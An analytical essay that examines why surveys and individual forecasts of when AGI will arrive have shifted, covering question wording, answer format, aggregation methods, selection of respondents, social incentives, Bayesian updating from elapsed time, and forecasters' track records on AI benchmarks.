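With so many definitions, a writer can produce almost any trend by choosing which survey results to compare. The most-cited researchers surveyed in 2013 gave a median of 2050. In the 2024 ESPAI, the date for "every task" was 2042, eight years earlier, while the date for every occupation was 2098, 48 years later.

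Harder milestones don't always get later dates, so readers can't simply correct for the wording. The summit's definition includes plumbing and surgery, while LEAP's leaves out physical work, yet the summit's median was 17 years earlier. Since the harder milestone got the earlier date, such a large difference must come mostly from who answered.

Wording can still have a very large effect on a single group's forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or bring about a comparably profound change.

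### Tasks and occupations

The ESPAI organisers tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning researchers different questions. In 2023 some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined date was 2047. Others were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined date was 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later, and Grace and colleagues did not know why. The preceding questions may be one reason. Before the occupation question, the organisers asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last for machines to take over.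 Having just pictured such a job, respondents may well have given a later date for automating all jobs. Also, only the people who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The answers to the two questions also changed differently between 2016 and 2022. The task date hardly moved, but the occupation date went from 2136 to 2164, as if researchers had become much more pessimistic. Both dates moved earlier after 2022. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the groups held different opinions, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 is strong evidence that those opinions were unsettled.

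### Asking for a year or for a probability

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Adamczewski published the raw answers to the 2023 task question. Researchers asked for the number of years until machines had a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median of 20 years. Others, asked for the chance that this would happen within 20 years, gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only for a period of 40 years. So the same population expected human-level AI in about 2043 or about 2063, depending on whether the survey asked for a number of years or a probability.

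The effect was even stronger for occupations. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 70 years. But when the organisers asked for the chance within 50 years, the median answer was only 10%.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, when researchers asked for years forecast waits 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities. When they analysed the question's form together with facts about the respondents, only the form significantly predicted the length of the forecast wait.

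The form of the question affects comparisons with the older polls. Respondents at Oxford in 2011, and again in 2012 and 2013, supplied years, which is the form that produces earlier dates. The published ESPAI date, 2047, combines both forms. The most-cited authors' 2050 should therefore be compared with 2043, the date from ESPAI respondents who also supplied years. On that comparison, researchers' dates moved seven years earlier over the decade, rather than the three suggested by the published date.

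The summit's attendees also answered with years. Their median was 2033, nine years earlier than the 2024 ESPAI date. But if mixing question forms made that date four years later, as it did in 2023, the real gap between AI safety researchers and AI researchers is closer to five years.

### Turning many answers into one date

How the organisers combine the answers affects the result. Suppose five researchers put the chance that machines can do every occupation by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 5%, 70% and 90%. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. The real answers looked rather like this, with a large majority giving very low probabilities for 2060 and a minority giving high ones.

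Grace and colleagues used the mean and reported answers about tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski used the median and pooled the two questions with equal weight, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. He had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement and very low confidence that the median was better than the mean.

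He pooled the answers because people quote one date anyway, usually the earlier one. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. The public impression that AI researchers expect AGI around the middle of the century comes partly from quoting the earlier date. It also hides how much they disagree. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the pooled answers ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

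Organisers can also misreport what they asked. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, at first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. A forum critic who writes as titotal pointed out that the panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. That expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

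At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The organisers corrected their text but defended the design, because they can count the panel's votes in 2030, whereas nobody can objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid.

These effects are all large, but the ESPAI questions stayed almost the same, so wording explains very little of the shift between 2022 and 2024. Wording matters much more in comparisons between a poll from 2011 and one from 2026.

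### Who joins and who stays away

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Suppose a hundred students all know the same facts, and their median dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2129. The median for the whole group is about 2080, but if only those with a date before 2060 go into the field, the field's median will be about 2045.

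In the collected public predictions, AGI researchers' dates were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the bias because the gap could have other causes. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests two. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see what others will learn later.

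The same filter applies to AI safety. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to spend a career preparing for it. One critic of the February 2026 summit survey made this point about its forecast dates. The critic added that people who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Another critic said the organisers had chosen guests from one cluster of opinion, recommended memos by some of its most prominent members, polled the guests, and presented the results as what leaders in the field believed. This critic guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk.

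The organisers replied that an event about existential risk would attract people concerned about it. They thought many guests had answered before reading the memos, and said guests' votes soon determined which memos were prominent. They also warned in their published results that the sample was self-selected.

The second critic objected mainly to the survey's results on priorities, and it is less clear that inviting a broader group would have produced later dates. Critics considered several groups poorly represented, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people at Anthropic. The academics would probably have given later dates, but Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Inviting all of them might have widened the spread of forecasts without moving the median much.

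Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (r = -0.25). This suggests that inviting people because they were concerned would make the dates only slightly earlier. However, most unconcerned people had stayed away, and their absence makes any such correlation look weaker than it is.

The 2011 Oxford conference drew a different audience from the summit's. The Future of Humanity Institute described it as a long weekend for experts and students from philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and the first day covered a philosopher's book about the unity of consciousness. Many attendees were curious about AI, whereas the summit's guests had built careers on its dangers. Some of the 17-year gap between the two medians must come from this difference.

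It is hard to say how much of the change comes from who was asked. In 2011, the closest equivalent of the summit's guests would have been the staff of the Singularity Institute. If Eliezer Yudkowsky's rough dividing line of 2040 was typical of them, the shift shrinks from 17 years to seven. But Carl Shulman, who also worked there, gave 2083.

Who is asked also affects the surveys of AI researchers. In each of the first three ESPAI waves, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In one of Zhang and colleagues' analyses, their expected wait was 49% shorter. If the share of the field's authors who come from Asian universities grows, the combined date will move earlier even if nobody revises a forecast. This could matter over a decade, but the profession can't have changed enough in fourteen months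 to explain the 13-year shift of 2023.

AI safety researchers also cannot have caused the change by replying to the survey in large numbers. AI Impacts accepts in its FAQ that they are probably more likely to reply, but only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had been certain of human-level AI by 2047, the other respondents would still have given it an average chance of about 44%.

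Turnover among respondents may also have hidden a change of opinion. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' new respondents gave about the same date as respondents to the 2016 survey had, while the 49 people who answered both times gave a date 14 years later than they had before. Longer-standing researchers may have become more pessimistic while more hopeful newcomers kept the average steady. This is only a possibility, because the group of 49 is small and the newcomers were given a definition that was slightly easier to meet.

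Forecasting contests have the same problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a contest whose organisers found the 421 participants mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter. The participants were mostly junior and tended to expect AGI fairly soon.

### The cost of giving an early date

People may have kept early dates for AGI to themselves in 2010 and felt free to state them later. There is good evidence that the subject was embarrassing. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the author recalls assuming in 2005, like his peers, that Ray Kurzweil was crazy. A year later he took the Singularity Institute seriously but disliked mentioning it, because the word "singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. Müller and Bostrom evidently expected a similar reaction to their poll.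 Their invitation urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and promised anonymity.

That promise of anonymity is a problem for this explanation. An anonymous respondent risks nothing by writing 2030, so if many researchers had secretly expected AGI by then, the poll should have shown it, but the most-cited authors gave a median of 2050. The Oxford survey was also anonymous and gave the same date. The AGI-09 survey was not anonymous and gave earlier dates, although people at a conference on building AGI would not have been ashamed of expecting it soon.

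A subtler version of the charge is that respectability affected what people believed as well as what they said. Dates near 2050 appeared at Oxford in 2011, among the most-cited authors in 2013 and in Ajeya Cotra's model in 2020. Such a date is close enough to justify research but far enough away not to sound like Kurzweil. The Astral Codex Ten commenter who suspected social pressure behind Cotra's date also pointed to a colleague of hers who had given a low estimate of existential risk. Cotra and the colleague both later revised their numbers in the direction opinion around them was moving, and Cotra said that events explained only a small part of her revision. Another reader, who had once thought that people's wish to live to see AGI made their dates too early, replied to the commenter and agreed that the bias had run the other way.

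Cotra and her colleague revised their forecasts before ChatGPT and before the largest shift in opinion, so they were not simply following the crowd. Another commenter objected to the whole line of argument, having found that guesses about people's motives are easy to justify and usually make forecasts worse. Rounding may also explain some of the agreement. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that people at Oxford typically rounded their answers to the decade, and 2050 is an obvious round number.

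More recently, early dates have attracted money and attention, most clearly for the heads of AI companies, who need investors to pay for data centres and can raise more if AGI seems close. According to the LEAP report, as quoted by titotal, they were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions.

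A commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong, however. Company heads see models months before anyone else, and in 2025 Dario Amodei moved his forecast to a later date, which would be odd if it were only a sales pitch. The panel's forecast also now looks too cautious. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the report came out.

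The incentives for safety researchers were more mixed. When Open Philanthropy was the main funder, its own researchers favoured dates around mid-century, so applicants had little to gain from insisting on 2030. Critics have suggested that the ESPAI organisers might want results that please their funders. The organisers answered that money for such surveys was easy to find, and that they had spent about $100,000 on paying respondents so that the sample would not consist of enthusiasts.

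Public statements are also a worse guide than surveys because they overrepresent people who expect AI soon. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A collection of predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not that of his opponent, Mitchell Kapor, because denying that AI will arrive by a given date doesn't look like a prediction. Similarly, when people write books about life in 2050, those who expect AI before then will describe it, while those who expect it later may never mention it. As the subject became more popular, more such books and interviews appeared, and early dates became more visible whether or not they became more common.

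### People who changed their own answers

Changes in who is asked or what is asked cannot explain why one person gives a different date for the same milestone a few years later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* follows individual forecasters, since an average may move only because different people are contributing to it. Most of them moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, and so did all of those who revised a forecast between January and April 2026.

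These records have some of the same problems as surveys. Some forecasters changed their definition of AGI between forecasts, and the compiler used a loose standard for which definitions counted as similar. The sample is also unusual. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't give specific dates, and those who do rarely update them.

Some individual revisions could still reflect a change in what people dared to say, if they had privately expected AGI soon all along. That explanation fits Matthew Barnett poorly, because in 2022 he offered to bet his own money against rapid progress. He conceded the following year.

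## Tests that separate the explanations

Records like Matthew Barnett's show that some people changed their minds, but not how much evidence it took. The passing of time alone changes a forecast, so a useful starting point is to work out what a forecast from around 2010 would be now if the forecaster had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

### Sixteen years without AGI

The medians that Sandberg and Bostrom reported from Oxford in 2011 were 10% by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Suppose these were one person's forecast. The calculation needs four assumptions:

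- Each date means the end of that year.
- The chance starts at zero at the end of 2010 and rises in straight lines between the three points.
- AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. (Some people in the Cybernews poll would disagree.)
- The forecaster hears no other news about AI, good or bad.

By then, 16 of the 18 years before the end of 2028 have passed, and they held 16/18 of the first 10% of probability, or 8.9%. The forecaster rules those years out and spreads the remaining 91.1% over the future. Half of 91.1% is 45.6%, so the new median falls where the original curve reached 8.9% + 45.6%, or about 54.4%. After 2050 the curve rises by only 0.4 percentage points a year, so the last 4.4 points take another 11 years, and the median moves from 2050 to 2061 without any news.

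The same method gives an 11% chance of AGI by the end of 2033, the median year at the 2026 summit. The original curve reached 19.1% by then, and the 11% comes from subtracting the 8.9% and dividing by 91.1%. That is odds of about 1 to 8, so to raise the chance to 50%, this person would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8. Three independent results would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2033 as in one where it doesn't.

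The 2061 date is sensitive to the straight lines, which make the curve flatten abruptly in 2050. If the curve were still rising by one percentage point a year just after 2050, the new median would be about 2055. The factor of 8 doesn't depend on the curve after 2050, though a smoother curve before 2050 would probably raise the factor somewhat.

Much weaker evidence, a Bayes factor of only 1.2, would have been enough to keep the median at 2050. The shift in the ESPAI survey between 2022 and 2023 also required weaker evidence than its size suggests. In the 2022 wave, the combined curve passed 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so linear interpolation puts it at about 33% in 2047. In the 2023 wave, the curve reached 50% in 2047. Moving from 33% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of two. Modest evidence can move a forecast's median by 13 years when the forecast is spread over many decades.

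### The same calculation for Shane Legg

Legg's forecast had a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028, and he later described it as log-normal. Those two dates are enough to fix the whole curve. Counted from the end of 2009, the most likely year (the mode) is 16 years away and the mean is 19. In a log-normal distribution,

mode = exp(μ − σ²) and mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gives σ² = (2/3) × ln(19/16), so σ is about 0.34. The median, exp(μ), is 17.9 years, or late 2027.

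| | Oxford medians, 2011 | Legg, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Original median | 2050 | 2027 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2026 | 9% | 44% |
| Median at the end of 2026, with no news | 2061 | 2031 |
| Chance by the end of 2033, with no news | 11% | 65% |
| Bayes factor needed for a 50% chance by 2033 | 8 | None |

Two people who both now give a date in the early 2030s may therefore have reached it in very different ways. One may have started from the Oxford forecast and seen strong evidence that AGI was closer than it had seemed, while the other started from Legg's and reached the same date just because time passed without AGI. Legg could even have seen evidence that was about twice as likely if AGI weren't coming by 2033 as if it were, and still have given AGI an even chance by then.

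*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk and Lipson, 1994) discusses this kind of reasoning, which also applies to waiting for a bus that may never come. By this reasoning, each failure lowers the chance of ever succeeding but can raise the chance that the next attempt will succeed, which people find strange. On Legg's original curve, the chance of AGI arriving in 2027 was about 7%. If 2026 ends without AGI, that chance rises to 12%.

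The Decoder reported that in December 2025 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. With no news, his original curve would by then have given about 32%, so waiting alone doesn't explain his forecast, and he needed a Bayes factor of about 2. Someone starting from the Oxford medians would have needed a factor of 54. But if Legg meant full AGI in 2009, he has hardly updated at all. He now expects full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, and his original curve with no news would have had a median of early 2031.

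These results depend on which of Legg's forecasts is used. The log-normal curve has a 90% range of about 2020 to 2041, while the range he published in 2009 was 2018 to 2036, according to Al Fin. Joining his answers to Alexander Kruel (2018, 2028 and 2050) with straight lines gives a no-news median of about 2040 and only a 29% chance of AGI by 2033. With those answers, he would need a Bayes factor of about 2.4 to reach 50% by 2033, still far less than the Oxford attendee would need.

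### Whether the results were really surprising

New evidence can explain a large change to a forecast only if the forecaster hadn't expected that evidence. People's memories of what they expected are unreliable, so the best test uses probabilities they wrote down beforehand.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected such probabilities from 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

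| What AI did | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by a larger margin, but they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to be capturing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

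The Olympiad result alone was nearly four times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. The four AI results together would be about 65 times as likely if they were independent, but the real ratio is much lower because better language models contributed to all of them. Anyone who had shared the superforecasters' picture of AI in 2022 had good reason to revise it.

The tournament helps less in deciding whom to trust about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits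 such rules. Forecasters who were more accurate about the near future did not differ consistently from the others in their views on the long-term risks.

### AI researchers' forecasts of particular tasks

In the 2016 ESPAI, researchers predicted when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) estimated that their answers implied AI would be able to do about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and found that it could do ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Lengthening all their predicted times by half, or shortening them by a third, would have made the score worse. As a group, they had neither overestimated nor underestimated the speed of progress.

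The 2022 wave did worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had managed earlier than its respondents expected and none that it had managed late. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because he made the count within about a year of the survey. Nearly all the predicted dates were still in the future, so those tasks could have come early but could not yet be late. AI had already managed a few of the nine before the survey.

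The forecasts for five of the other tasks are harder to excuse. Respondents had expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, but according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT could do them three months after the survey closed. Alexander suspects that researchers named a wait that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. People who think a problem is hard but not hopeless may say "six years" whenever anyone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical task slipped by three years, half as much as it would have if researchers had always named the same wait.

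Researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In 2016 they saw a 50% chance that by 2066 AI would prove new theorems good enough for a top journal. In 2022 they moved that date to 2037. AI was proving such theorems in 2026, 40 years before the first date and 11 years before the second.

### Early and late dates, equal accuracy

If people who expect AGI soon understood AI better than those who expect it late, they should also be better at predicting what AI will do next year. The contest with 421 participants that Epoch AI reviewed offers a direct comparison. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and the rest expected it later. These were the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025:

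| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

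The participants who expected AGI sooner predicted higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected AGI later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Someone can expect AGI to arrive late and still forecast high test scores. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for example, disagree mainly about how much progress towards AGI a high test score indicates. Another year of accurate forecasts can't settle that, because both would fit the same scores into their different views. This is the strongest evidence in the accuracy data for the explanation based on starting assumptions.

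Revenue might have helped the two camps agree, because it measures how useful AI is to paying customers, but even this unusually optimistic group expected only about half of what the companies earned. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, likewise found in her review for Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, *AI 2027* also overestimated a test score, forecasting 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

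Forecasters underestimated AI badly in 2022, were about right or slightly too optimistic on several tests in 2025, and then underestimated it again. LEAP's experts, surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025, expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than the percentage suggests. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 33% five years earlier than the experts expected.

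Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were also too slow. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. By August, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, but none had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that any could manage a child's birthday party.

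Cotra did not think she had to raise her probability of the most extreme outcomes by a matching amount. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to do best on those. The same bias affects most forecasts that anyone can score. Forecasters can clearly settle a prediction about a mathematics test within a year or two, but they may never get a clear answer on whether AI can run a department.

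### What older predictions can tell us

AGI forecasters have never had the feedback that forecasters of test scores get. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gave this lack of feedback as the main reason to expect expert predictions of AGI to be poor.

Armstrong and Sotala converted each of 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive into a single year. Experts often disagreed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference and that everyone should be much less certain about dates.

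They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, such as faster chips, from progress that needs new insight. People can forecast the first fairly well but have little idea when an insight will come. For example, they thought mathematicians could hardly estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. A forecast based on hardware is sound only if the forecaster has shown that AGI needs no such insights, and they found that forecasters often left this out.

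Muehlhauser (2016) gives a reason to be careful with these patterns. About 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed. Contractors for the Singularity Institute had found most of the predictions, and they might have found quite different ones if they had spent time with machine learning researchers. Experts and non-experts in this collection may have made similar predictions partly because many of them knew one another.

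Muehlhauser also tested the common argument that people should discount any forecast of early AGI because AI has always been overhyped. He read the original sources and found that the hype between 1956 and 1973 was real but that later writers exaggerated it. For example, when Herbert Simon predicted that machines would do any human work within twenty years, he also listed jobs in which he expected people to keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky denied telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

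A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than either quotation. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Linear interpolation between those answers gives a median of about 2014. Most of these experts therefore expected human-level AI too early, while experts in 2022 expected many narrower achievements too late. Because forecasts have erred in both directions, past errors give no simple rule for whether to shift a new forecast earlier or later.

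The boom of the early 1980s is weaker evidence of overoptimism about AGI than people often assume, because it was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs. The search for predictions found only three of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Most of the field had stopped naming dates, and all three predictions extrapolated computing power on the assumption that hardware was what mattered.

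Armstrong and Sotala's pattern also suggests a test of later surveys. If researchers always put AGI about the same number of years away, the expected wait should stay constant, but if they hold to a fixed date, it should shrink by one year each year. In ESPAI, the wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, or about one year per year, so researchers were holding to a date. By December 2024 it had shrunk by another 20 years, far faster than either habit would produce.

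### When a date should move

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the records of people who give more than one forecast.

| Explanation | When one person's date should change | When a survey's date should change |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | After AI does something that person thought unlikely | After surprising results, even if the question and the kind of people asked stay the same |
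| Starting assumptions | After a new argument or forecasting model, even if AI has not improved | As more people adopt the new assumption |
| Who is asked, and what | Not at all, if the question is the same | Only when the sample or the question changes |

The years from 2016 to 2019 fit the last row fairly well. The surveys' combined date didn't change, and the 49 researchers whom Zhang and colleagues matched with their earlier answers showed no sign of moving to an earlier date. The years from 2022 to 2024 don't fit it, since the date moved by 18 years while the ESPAI question stayed the same. The cleanest test would compare the answers of researchers who replied both before and after ChatGPT's release. But repeat respondents are scarce even in large surveys. According to Alexander, only about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016.

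Cotra's 2022 revision matches the prediction in the second row, since she attributed it mostly to further thinking. But a new forecasting method doesn't always change the date much. The methods that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 made its dates only slightly earlier, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the main gain was confidence.

Evidence is harder to tell from assumptions when a forecast date keeps moving in the same direction. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next year should move now. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed* reports that the Metaculus date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The source treats this as forecasters being surprised repeatedly. They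 may also have been slow to give up an assumption that the first surprise had already undermined. Since 2025 the Metaculus date has moved in both directions.

The new-evidence explanation also predicts that the most surprised people will revise the most. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to AI's later successes, so they should have moved further as AI kept improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel fits this prediction. When a question about AI's impact was repeated, superforecasters raised their average rating by about twice as much as experts did. But the panel and the tournament did not have the same participants, and superforecasters started from a lower rating, which left them more room to rise.
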